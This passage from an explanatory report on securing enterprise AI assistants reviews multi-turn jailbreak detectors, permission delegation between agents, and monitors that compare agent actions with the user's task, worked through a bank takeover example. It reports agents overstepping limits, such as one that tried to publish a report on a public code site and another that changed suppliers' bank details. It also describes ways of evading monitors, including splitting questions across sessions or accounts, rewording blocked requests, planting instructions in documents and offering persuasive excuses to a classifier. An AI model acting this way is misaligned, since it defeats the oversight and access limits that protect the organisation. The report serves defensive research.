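The other signals were no more dependable. Leaving out refusals did not change the AUROC, and leaving out drift raised it to 0.672. The keyword-based refusal signal agreed with labels from Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on only 11.5% of 200 samples. Llama Guard was labelling unsafe content rather than refusals, so there was little reason to expect close agreement, but the check does not support the keyword method either.

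A learned version did much better. It is a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters that stores its session state as a list of 128 numbers. After each turn, it updates the list using the three signals and five other inputs, such as the length of the response and the score from an existing turn-level filter. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the template conversations but fell to 0.829 when another model paraphrased the templates, so the network had partly memorised their wording.

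The network also performed poorly on kinds of attack it had not been trained on. After training on the other two kinds in the original set, it had an AUROC of 0.447 on fragmented requests and 0.000 on the collection of facts. Both scores were still below 0.5 after training on four kinds in a larger, paraphrased set. An organisation that adopts this design should expect to retrain it as new methods of attack appear.

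For a harder test, Mishra and colleagues used 750 attack conversations from the CoSafe collection, which they describe as human-written. They added 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. All had three user turns.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Whole transcript | 0.997 |
| Learned session state | Eight values per turn | 0.919 |
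| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Whole transcript | 0.695 |

The learned state did well considering it was trained only on artificial conversations, and a variant that Mishra and colleagues trained to ignore differences between attack types reached 0.929. But Qwen3Guard was clearly better, and Llama Guard was much worse despite scoring 0.996 on artificial conversations. An organisation's choice of classifier may matter more than its choice between rereading the text and keeping a state. The harmful and harmless conversations also came from different collections, and the network receives the length of each response, so it may have learned to tell the collections apart partly by their style.

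Mishra and colleagues also report that Qwen3Guard flags every harmless conversation at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks. This can't be right for a detector with an AUROC of 0.997. Each percentage point of false positives at that threshold lowers AUROC by at least 0.001, so the true rate can be at most about 3%. Tied scores may have caused the error.

Speed is the main argument for a session state, but the implementation does not yet deliver it. The network takes a fraction of a millisecond on an eight-turn session, but calculating the three signals takes 73 milliseconds for each new turn. Llama Guard read an entire eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. At 128 turns, calculating the signals takes 1.7 seconds because the software recalculates everything from the start of the conversation. Updating the signals from the new turn alone would remove most of this delay.

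### Length, and thresholds that do not transfer

CoSafe has a flaw as a benchmark. In the full collection, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns, while all 1,050 other conversations have one. A program that only counted user turns would score a perfect AUROC of 1, so the plain weighted sum's score of 0.9999 is less impressive than it looks.

Mishra and colleagues found the problem themselves and compared the attacks with 132 harmless chats of the same length. The AUROC of the weighted sum fell to 0.083, far worse than guessing. Harmless users move between subjects, while an attacker often keeps to one. Drift may therefore be a poor sign of danger in a general office assistant, where someone might move from a spreadsheet formula to a leaving speech within minutes. It is more promising for an assistant with a narrow job.

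The flaw also made the threshold too low. One-turn conversations cannot drift, so a threshold of 0.018 was enough to separate them from the attacks. When applied to a sample of 120 harmless chats with several turns, the same threshold flagged all 120. The detector would have been useless in practice despite its nearly perfect test result.

A better benchmark does not remove this danger. With five kinds of attack in the paraphrased set, the variant that ignores attack types needed a threshold of 0.476 to catch 90% of attacks. That threshold also flagged all of 1,000 harmless ShareGPT chats. Raising it to 0.492 flagged none of the chats and still caught every attack in the test set. A gap of 0.016 is uncomfortably small, since a slight change in how people use the assistant could push ordinary conversations over the threshold.

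A threshold can also miss most attacks. The learned state ranked the 750 CoSafe attacks above harmless chats well, with an AUROC of 0.919. But with the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, while flagging 1.8% of the harmless chats.

Mishra and colleagues recommend using harmless traffic to set the threshold at a tolerable false positive rate, then measuring how many attacks the detector catches. This suits a bank, which has plenty of ordinary conversations and few known attacks. But they chose and assessed their own threshold on the same 1,000 chats, which makes the result look better than it should. The bank should set its threshold on one sample and check it on another, and repeat this when it changes the model or gives the assistant to a new department.

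### When history clears the user

Earlier turns can also show that an odd-looking message is harmless. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested this with a detector that compares texts by meaning. They trained an encoder to give harmful texts similar embeddings and to keep them apart from harmless ones. They then grouped the embeddings and took the centre of each group as a "prototype". The detector scores a new text by its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and the nearest harmless one, *d*ᵦ:

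*p* = σ((*d*ᵦ − *d*ₕ) ÷ *T*)

The score *p* is high when the text lies closer to the harmful prototype, and *T* controls how sharply it changes.

Qiu and Li replayed conversations one user turn at a time, giving the detector either the current turn alone or all the user's turns so far. They counted a conversation as flagged if any score crossed the threshold. Using all the turns so far cut the false positive rate from 51.22% to 21.95% and the share of missed attacks from 6.34% to 4.23%. Based on the test set's size and make-up, wrongly flagged harmless conversations fell from 168 to 72 out of 328, and missed attacks fell from 36 to 24 out of 568.

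Adding the conversation history reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do. About half of the harmless conversations used toxic vocabulary for innocent purposes, which the rest of the conversation presumably made clearer. The test was narrow, because the attacks all relied on word substitution and the detector received none of the model's responses. A monitor that wrongly stopped 22% of harmless conversations would also be intolerable in an office. A conventional classifier using the same embeddings flagged every conversation, with or without history, at a threshold that Qiu and Li had chosen on complete prompts, so this threshold too failed when the form of the input changed.

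### Several sessions, several accounts

All four studies score one conversation at a time. Mishra and colleagues' monitor starts each session with an empty record, so an analyst can reset it by opening a new chat.

In the Orion example, the disclosure signal reaches 1 if the model reveals all four facts in one session. If it reveals each in a separate session, the highest signal is 0.35 × (1/4)² ÷ 0.75, or 0.029, in the session that reveals the bid price. The signal rises as disclosures accumulate within a session but stays close to zero after a single serious one, so the bank also needs a check on each response.

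The bank could keep the disclosure record for each employee instead of each session, and would then have to decide how long old entries should count. Mishra and colleagues suggest letting entries fade during long sessions, and the bank could do the same across weeks. But with a half-life of one week, a fact disclosed four weeks ago would count for a sixteenth of its original weight, so a patient person could wait until earlier disclosures counted for little. Without fading, long-serving staff would accumulate high scores by doing their jobs.

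Two employees could also divide the questions between them. To detect this, the bank could keep a record for each project, adding up what the assistant has revealed about Orion to everyone outside the team. This would catch people who cooperate, but it would also combine answers given to people who have never met. If a lawyer learns the client's name and someone in facilities learns the timetable, the next person to ask an innocent question may trigger an alert. It is therefore better to use the alert to prompt someone to review the requests together than to block the last person who asked.

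## How does the user's identity limit what the system may do?

To record what the assistant has told people outside the Orion team, the bank must know who is asking. Once it does, it can also check whether the analyst is allowed to open the Orion folder.

### A login and a claim

Anyone can type "I am the administrator". The model may believe it, because the sentence is just more text in the context window.

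The analyst signs in outside the conversation, and the bank's identity provider issues a token, a small piece of data that contains her identity, an expiry time and a digital signature that other services can verify but not produce. If the harness passes the token to the policy engine without putting it in the context window, nothing the model reads or writes can alter it. The claim to be an administrator may then change the wording of an answer, but it won't grant access to a folder.

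Some schemes that look like authentication rely on an unverified claim of identity. Amazon's terms require shopping agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in each web request. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. Any program can send the snippet, and Meta's agent leaves it out.

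Signed tokens can fail too if someone steals the signing key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency.

### Three ways to write permissions

Once the bank knows who is asking, it needs rules about what that person may do. Most rules follow one of three models or a mixture of them.

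| Model | What decides access | A rule for Orion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The person's job | Takeover analysts may read deal folders | Every takeover analyst can read every deal |
| Attribute-based | Properties of the person, the document and the circumstances | Staff cleared for restricted files may read them until the deal closes | One outdated attribute gives the wrong answer |
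| Relationship-based | Recorded links between people, groups and documents | Members of the Orion team may read what is in the Orion folder | Someone has to keep the team list current |

The third model suits Orion best, because the bank wants to confine the secret to one team. Google's Zanzibar system uses this model at very large scale. Attributes are useful for conditions that a team list can't express. *AGL-1* (2026) proposes limiting retrieval by geography, customer relationship, expiry date and business purpose, among others. Purpose is harder to check than the others because the bank has no record of it.

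### Permissions have to apply at retrieval

*Securing the Agent* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks documents by relevance without checking authorisation, so it can return confidential text because that text scores highest. A question about "the takeover timetable" would fetch Orion passages for anyone in the bank.

Telling the model not to reveal restricted passages is not enough, because models make mistakes about access even without a planted instruction. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to judge whether a user's role allowed a request, and the model was right 85% of the time on artificial data. That error rate is too high for the model to control access alone, but *ARBITER* offers the method as an addition to ordinary role checks.

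Keeping forbidden text away from the model is safer. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists the usual methods: label each passage and search only those the user may read, keep a separate index for each group, or put a gateway in front of the database. If the search picks the ten closest passages and only then removes the forbidden ones, the analyst may get nothing, even though she could have read the eleventh. If the removal step failed, she would get all ten passages, including the forbidden ones.

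*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. In one test it reports, leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries when the database checked every record. If both rates come from runs of that size, that is a difference of two leaks, which could be chance. A better reason to check records in the database is that it applies the same fixed rule to every one.

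That rule depends on accurate labels. The survey also describes retrieval defences that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. Labels also go out of date. If the search index copies permissions from the bank's records once a night, a person who leaves the team in the morning can still search the folder all day. A learned confidentiality filter caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when users left out the project's name, so "Summarise the takeover file" might get past a filter that blocks "Summarise the Orion file".

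Permissions on individual documents do not control what a model can infer by combining them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can infer secrets from harmless fragments. For example, an analyst who may read travel bookings and the lawyers' calendars could ask the model which company the bank's client is about to buy. The review recommends checking names and other entities again before the retrieved text reaches the model. This would help protect a secret the bank has listed, but nobody can list every revealing combination in advance.

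The bank has to check Dana's permissions before it emails her the summary, and it likewise has to check every reader's permissions when several people share a conversation. In a group chat between the analyst and a facilities manager, the assistant should retrieve only what both are allowed to read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) extends this principle to training. If the bank trains a model on the Orion folder, the model may repeat the bid price to anyone who uses it, so only people who can read the folder should be able to use the model.

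### The confused deputy

If the assistant serves the whole bank, its account can probably open far more than any one employee can. An analyst without access to the Orion file could ask the assistant to fetch it for her. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

The same confusion can arise between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and instructs a second agent, which has that permission, to act instead. The second agent may well comply, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

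The remedy is to calculate what the whole chain may do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls the chain a composite principal. A principal is the person, program or chain of both on whose authority an action is taken. If *K*₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who starts the task, and *K*₁ to *K*ₙ are those of the agents that follow, then:

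effective authority = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means "held by both", so the chain has only the permissions that every link holds, and expired ones do not count. Suppose an analyst on the Orion team instructs the assistant, which instructs a separate email agent:

| Permission | Analyst | Assistant | Email agent | Assistant, acting for the analyst | Email agent, acting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
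| Read the Orion folder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read payroll records | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send email inside the bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send email outside the bank | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The assistant can read payroll records when it works for the payroll department, but not when it works for this analyst. It also can't send the summary outside the bank by passing the job to an agent that could. If the analyst were not on the Orion team, the first cell would change to "No" and the assistant could not open the folder for her, even if its own account had access.

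Tallam adds the stricter condition that each link may pass on only permissions it already has. If every link met this condition, the last set in the chain would already be the intersection. The sets in the table don't meet it because the bank gave each agent its own standing account, so the bank has to calculate the intersection for each action.

As long as every action passes through an enforcement point that applies the rule, the email agent can do only what both the analyst and the assistant are allowed to do, even if a planted instruction misleads it. In Tallam's tests of a policy engine, the engine narrowed permissions correctly in every trial and took a few millionths of a second per decision. Those tests confirm that the program does what its design requires. Tallam argues for the design's security properties but does not formally prove them, and has not yet tested the full system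 on a benchmark of working agents.

### Misusing a permission that everyone holds

Suppose a hidden line in an Orion document tells the assistant to send its summary to someone inside the bank who is not on the team. Every link that reads the folder is allowed to read it, and every link may send internal email, so the rule permits both steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise points out that a token permitting "read documents" and "send email" contains nothing to stop an agent from combining the two to move confidential data. The rule also stops applying to the text once it leaves the folder. Here, the assistant hands the summary to an email agent that could not have opened the file.

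Tallam claims that narrowing authority rules out the classical confused deputy, which is right if the deputy lends out authority that its caller lacks. But *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for any case in which an agent has the authority and an attacker turns it to an unintended use, and narrowing authority doesn't prevent that. The stranger who wrote the hidden line is not part of the delegation chain, so the assistant carries out the stranger's instruction with the analyst's authority. An analyst who decides to leak the file herself also passes every check.

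Narrower permissions reduce the damage. In Tallam's scheme, each permission specifies a resource, an operation, any constraints and an expiry time. The bank could replace "send email inside the bank" with "send email to members of the Orion team until 10:15", which would defeat the hidden line. Someone must still choose those terms for each task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a model may choose them and cryptography prevents any later agent from widening them. That limits the spread of a bad choice, but if the model grants too much at the start, the cryptography protects the excess permissions too.

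### How a service can tell the agent from the analyst

To apply the rule, the document store has to know that the assistant is calling and that it is calling for the analyst. If the assistant simply presents her token, the two look identical. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, has an extension called token exchange that solves this for a single agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the procedure:

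1. The analyst signs in, and the assistant receives her token.
2. The assistant sends her token and its own credential to the bank's authorisation server.
3. The server issues a new token, with the analyst's identity in a field called *sub* (subject) and the assistant's in another called *act* (actor).
4. The document store verifies the new token and reads both names.

The store can now check both sets of permissions, and its log shows that the assistant opened the file for the analyst.

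The user's identity is harder to apply as a limit when a request passes through a longer chain of agents. Token exchange can record several agents as a nested list, but *Bounded Agents* notes that listing them does not narrow their authority. Tallam adds that an agent may request and receive a broader token than the previous agent held. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service trace a chain of several agents back to the person who started it.

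A credential called a macaroon builds the narrowing into its signature. Whoever holds one can add a restriction and calculate a new signature from the old:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

HMAC is a keyed function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The assistant adds "Orion team only" and passes on only the new signature, so the email agent can add further restrictions but cannot remove that one. The service that issued the macaroon knows the original key and can recalculate the whole series of signatures.

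Credentials should also expire quickly. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary API key (a fixed password for programs) or bearer token can use it, and that people often leave these credentials in plain text in configuration files and logs. Its remedies include short lifetimes and tokens that work only for a holder who can prove they have a matching key. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, recommends a proxy that attaches a short-lived credential to each call, so the agent never holds it.

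Giving grants a short lifetime also narrows a gap in Tallam's rule, which uses the permissions each link held when it delegated the task and so misses later withdrawals. If the bank removes the analyst from the Orion team at 10:05, a grant that expires at 10:15 still works for ten minutes, while one that expires on Friday works until then. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that withdrawing a permission should also interrupt a task already under way.

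NIST is developing guidance on agent identity and authorization. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how organisations should handle "on behalf of" delegation. NIST published ten design tenets in October. Under these tenets, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. But Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST says current standards do not fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked implementations is still to come.

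### Shared accounts and agents without users

Many older systems accept only one service account, a login that belongs to a program. If the assistant opens every file through such an account, the document store can't distinguish the analyst from the chief executive. The bank can put a gateway in front of the store to check the user's own permissions and keep the account's password away from the assistant. However, Thakker warns that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy. The proxy must check which agent is calling and where that agent may connect.

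The opposite arrangement, in which an agent runs on the analyst's laptop under her login, causes similar problems. The agent can access everything she can, and its actions appear in the logs as hers.

Some agents have no user. Thakker asks whether an agent does a task for one person or a job for the business. An agent that sorts customers' support tickets does a job for the business, so he would give it its own identity, with the right to read the queue and change only labels and routing. There are no user's rights to intersect with the agent's, so protection depends entirely on how narrowly the organisation defines the agent's own rights. Reusing an existing account is a tempting shortcut. *AI Agent Identity* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a hurried team runs on an existing service account with broad rights. Within two weeks, the agent has changed suppliers'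 bank details.

An unattended agent at the bank might write a digest of all current deals every night. It has to read every deal folder, so it should build each person's copy only from documents that person may open. The bank also needs a named owner for the agent. If an analyst schedules a weekly Orion summary and then changes department, the task should fail the following week if it runs on her authority, but it will continue until somebody stops it if it runs on the agent's authority.

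### Identity as a warning sign

Identity determines a user's permissions, but a monitor can also treat facts about the user as evidence that something is wrong, such as an unfamiliar device, a new location or activity at three in the morning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) recommends weighing such facts before granting access and asking the user to log in again when they suggest a stolen account.

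These signals are weak because stolen accounts are rare. Suppose there are a million sessions, ten of them by intruders, and that half of the intruders' sessions and 2% of everyone else's happen at night. The night sessions would include 5 by intruders and about 20,000 by employees. A night session is therefore 25 times more likely than average to be an intruder's, but only about one in 4,000 is. Blocking every night session would lock out people who work late shifts or with colleagues abroad, while logging in again would take them a few seconds. A fresh login won't stop the analyst who means to leak the file, since she can log in whenever the bank asks. Collecting people's hours and locations is also a form of employee monitoring, which has its own legal limits.

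A signal such as the user's device should be able to add a check or remove access, but never grant access. If a familiar laptop excused its user from the permission check, anyone who stole the laptop could skip the check too. Job titles need similar care because senior staff open more restricted files than others. A monitor that counts restricted files will flag them constantly, and an administrator tired of the alarms may exempt the accounts that could do the most harm.

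Signals designed for people work poorly for agents. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a webinar in which John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity organisation, pointed out that agents have no fixed location, may exist for only seconds and can be copied in large numbers. For the agent that writes the nightly digest, activity at three in the morning is normal, and no person is present to log in again. If the agent behaves oddly, the bank can suspend its credentials until its owner has reviewed what it was doing.

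## Can a monitor infer intent?

If the analyst is on the Orion team, she has the same permissions whether she wants to brief a colleague or help someone trade on the bid. A monitor might try to tell these cases apart by inferring her intent, but "intent" can mean three different things.

| Meaning of "intent" | In the Orion example | Evidence | Record to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's purpose | To brief a colleague, or to leak the bid | Her words, earlier requests and job | None, though a project list can make a purpose more plausible |
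| The task she gave the agent | Summarise the file and send it to Dana | Her messages | The messages themselves, which may not say which Dana |
| The plan the agent is following | Open the folder, write a page, email it | Its tool calls and any reasoning it writes | The log of calls, which covers only the steps so far |

Inferred intent is a monitor's estimate of the purpose behind a request or action, which may differ from any stated purpose. If a planted instruction misleads the agent, the agent's plan departs from the task, and a monitor can look for that departure. But if the analyst herself means to leak the file, the agent may carry out her task faithfully, so comparing the plan with the task would reveal nothing wrong.

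### Sorting requests

The simplest method sorts requests into permitted and restricted kinds before the agent starts work. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe an Intent Guard for CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. It works as follows:

1. An administrator writes a policy for each restricted kind of request, with keywords or a description in ordinary language.
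2. The guard looks for the keywords in a new request.
3. For policies with descriptions, it compares embeddings of the request and the description, and keeps the policies that pass a similarity threshold.
4. If several policies pass, a language model picks the best match and gives a confidence score and a reason.
5. If a blocking policy applies, the guard ends the task before the agent receives the request.

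In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, the guard stops a request to delete every contact in a customer database. They then simulate a reworded request that gets past it. The agent writes code to delete a database, but a separate rule detects the tool call and pauses for a person's approval.

On 26 business tasks, the agent's success rate was 46.2% without policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Some of the gain came from a guard that made the agent decline questions it could not answer. These results show that the policies make the agent more useful, but not how often the guard misses a harmful request or blocks a harmless one.

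Despite its name, the Intent Guard mostly classifies what someone wants done, not why. That is enough for operations the bank forbids to everyone, such as emailing deal documents to a private address. But like an input filter, it can't tell a briefing from a leak if the analyst uses the same words for both.

### Reading purpose from a conversation

A longer conversation provides more evidence. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a language model to make three assessments, with no special training:

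- **The current request** gets a risk score *R* from 1 to 5.
- **The conversation so far** gets a label of safe or unsafe. The model considers its form (such as role-play), whether the subjects are becoming more sensitive, and whether the turns look like steps towards a harmful goal. It then tries to work out what the user wants.
- **The latest response** gets a label for whether it might help someone do harm.

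The drift score described earlier measures only movement between topics. THRD's conversation check produces a suspected goal, which a reviewer can dispute. The system combines the assessments in a formula:

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(α*h*² + β*r*²)

Here *h* is a constant γ if the conversation check raised an alarm on the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. The response check sets *r* the same way, and α and β are weights.

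For example, if γ is 3, both weights are 0.5 and both checks raised alarms, the square root is 3. A mild request with *R* = 2 then scores 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25, compared with 2 without the alarms. A blatant request with *R* = 5 scores 5 either way, so history matters most when the current message looks harmless. The system adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns. It answers cautiously at a medium score and refuses at a high one. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

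Ma and colleagues tested THRD against X-Teaming, an attack that uses several models together to plan a conversation. On one set of harmful requests, THRD reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.0% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% against Llama-3-8B, both small open models. More than 70% of multi-turn attacks got past the first turn before THRD detected them, which supports using the conversation history to detect attacks.

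How much THRD increases false alarms is less clear. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, wrong refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. Many came from words such as "kill" in "kill the process". But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it does not measure how often THRD wrongly refuses in long, innocent conversations, which is an important gap because its refusals are permanent.

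THRD also looks for signs that someone is manipulating the model. An analyst who plans a leak but asks only ordinary questions about her own project may show no such signs. The response check runs after the user has received the response, so it would react to the bid price one turn too late.

### Comparing an action with the task

Checking whether an agent's actions fit its task is easier, because the monitor has the user's instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents AlignmentCheck, a monitor developed at Meta that gives a second language model the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and its proposed action. The second model describes the action, reasons about whether it serves the request, and returns a verdict.

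In one test, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent also tried to open a third site that the user had not mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged the attempt.

With Llama 4 Maverick as the second model, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of hijacked agents in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%. Completed tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so the check would have stopped about one in ten tasks that otherwise succeeded. Smaller models would have stopped many more of these tasks.

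AlignmentCheck prompts the second model to flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the request, and to assume the action is acceptable when in doubt. This rule is suited to detecting attacks that divert the agent to a different job. But copying the Orion summary to an extra address is closely related to sending it to Dana, so a model that followed the prompt literally might allow it.

Anthropic chose a stricter default for auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, anything the agent decides for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) does not authorise deleting them in bulk.

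Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without a classifier check. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It checks the action against rules for blocking, then exceptions, then what the user authorised. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders any action the first one flags.

| Anthropic's test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
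|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the task | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

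When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the user. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive than under THRD.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. A research firm showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the test is weaker evidence about cases where consent is in doubt.

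Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against recent Claude models running auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. The programmer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem.

### A tester, two Danas and a helpful agent

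Suppose someone asks the bank's assistant which outgoing emails its scanner fails to inspect. A security tester and an intruder could both ask this in the same words and follow it with equally methodical questions, so a monitor that reads only the conversation has no good way to tell them apart.

The bank can do better with a register of approved tests that lists the testers, systems and dates. The monitor can check whether the signed-in user is on the register and whether the question concerns a system in the test. Passing these checks shows that the account has permission, but not why the user is asking, since a dishonest tester or someone using a stolen account would pass too.

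OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, including "dual use" requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The overview does not explain how OpenAI flags users. A genuine tester's work could easily resemble an intruder's, so most of the people flagged may be innocent, as they would be with a flag on night sessions.

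The ambiguous Dana is a different problem, because the analyst knows whom she means but has not said. Suppose the address book lists one Dana on the Orion team and another in facilities. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such gaps, using 69 software-operations tasks. They worded each task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague, without changing the correct action. They ran the agents without asking anyone to confirm each action.

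When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Vague targets were the main reason they acted on the wrong object. They were hardly more cautious when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more damage. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, since most of the requests were deliberately incomplete.

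Anthropic intends auto mode to block actions whose targets the agent has guessed. But the classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls. If a user asked the agent to email Dana and the address book returned two Danas, the classifier would receive only the request and the proposed email, with nothing to show that there were two. A simple rule in the harness would work better. If a search for a recipient returned several people, the harness would ask the user to choose.

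An agent can also exceed its task while trying to help. If Dana can't open the Orion folder, the agent might change the folder's permissions so that she can. Anthropic describes a real case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The user's purpose was presumably innocent and the agent's plan served the task, but nobody had authorised the agent to make the report public.

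*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, suggests that Claude Code's auto mode often allows unsafe actions when the request is vague. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 prompts that varied in how clearly they defined the task. Auto mode's classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it evaluated, or 70.3%, and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of unsafe actions when file edits, which bypass the classifier, were included.

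These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the study deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Anthropic has also since strengthened the classifier. In tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, although that figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic.

### How much does a monitor need to know?

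The main argument against inferring intent from text is that a tester and an intruder can use the same words for different purposes, as with the Orion request. Someone who knows about the monitor can also easily add a legitimate-sounding reason to their request.

The text of an action may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 102 coding tasks in which a program secretly deletes or overwrites files, each paired with a harmless version that has the same request and command. The study varies the information a language model receives before it approves or blocks the command.

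| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Whole dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Giving the model more of the dialogue made it more likely to object but no better at recognising the harmless version of a harmful case. Wu and colleagues ran each command in a sandbox to observe its effects, and undid it if the model objected. When the model was given those effects, it did best without the dialogue, probably because destroying these files was wrong however the request was interpreted. An organisation can't undo an email sent to an outsider, but it can inspect the address and attachments in the tool call before sending it.

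A monitor usually only has to decide whether to allow an action, ask about it, narrow it or block it, which takes much less evidence than determining someone's purpose.

Asking the user helps when the task is unclear. Suppose emailing the wrong Dana would create 500 minutes of work for the bank, while answering a question takes the analyst half a minute. If her answer always prevents the mistake, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.5/500, or one in 1,000. The monitor only has to detect that there is some doubt about the recipient, not work out which Dana she means.

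A question won't stop an analyst who intends to leak the file, because she will confirm the request. Limiting what the assistant does can help whatever her purpose is. For example, the assistant could send a link that opens only for members of the Orion team, instead of attaching the summary. An honest analyst loses very little, and an outsider who receives the link can't use it.

Blocking suits actions that the organisation would not accept for any purpose. Auto mode now has "hard denies" for sending code or secrets to outside services. The classifier is not supposed to approve these actions even if the user asks, so users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

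This reply is more convincing for actions than for answers. Once the assistant has explained a weakness in the mail scanner, the bank can't restrict how the listener uses the explanation. Questions also become less useful when people see too many. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the paid testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A monitor should therefore prompt the user only about doubts the user can resolve.

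### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, which is why AlignmentCheck uses it. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes that it is transferring money because of instructions on a website.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the input to auto mode's classifier, because an agent could give a persuasive excuse for a dangerous action. When Anthropic included those messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the task. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The two companies may have reached different designs because they were worried about different failures. A hijacked agent may openly mention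 the instruction it is following, while an overeager one usually has a plausible justification.

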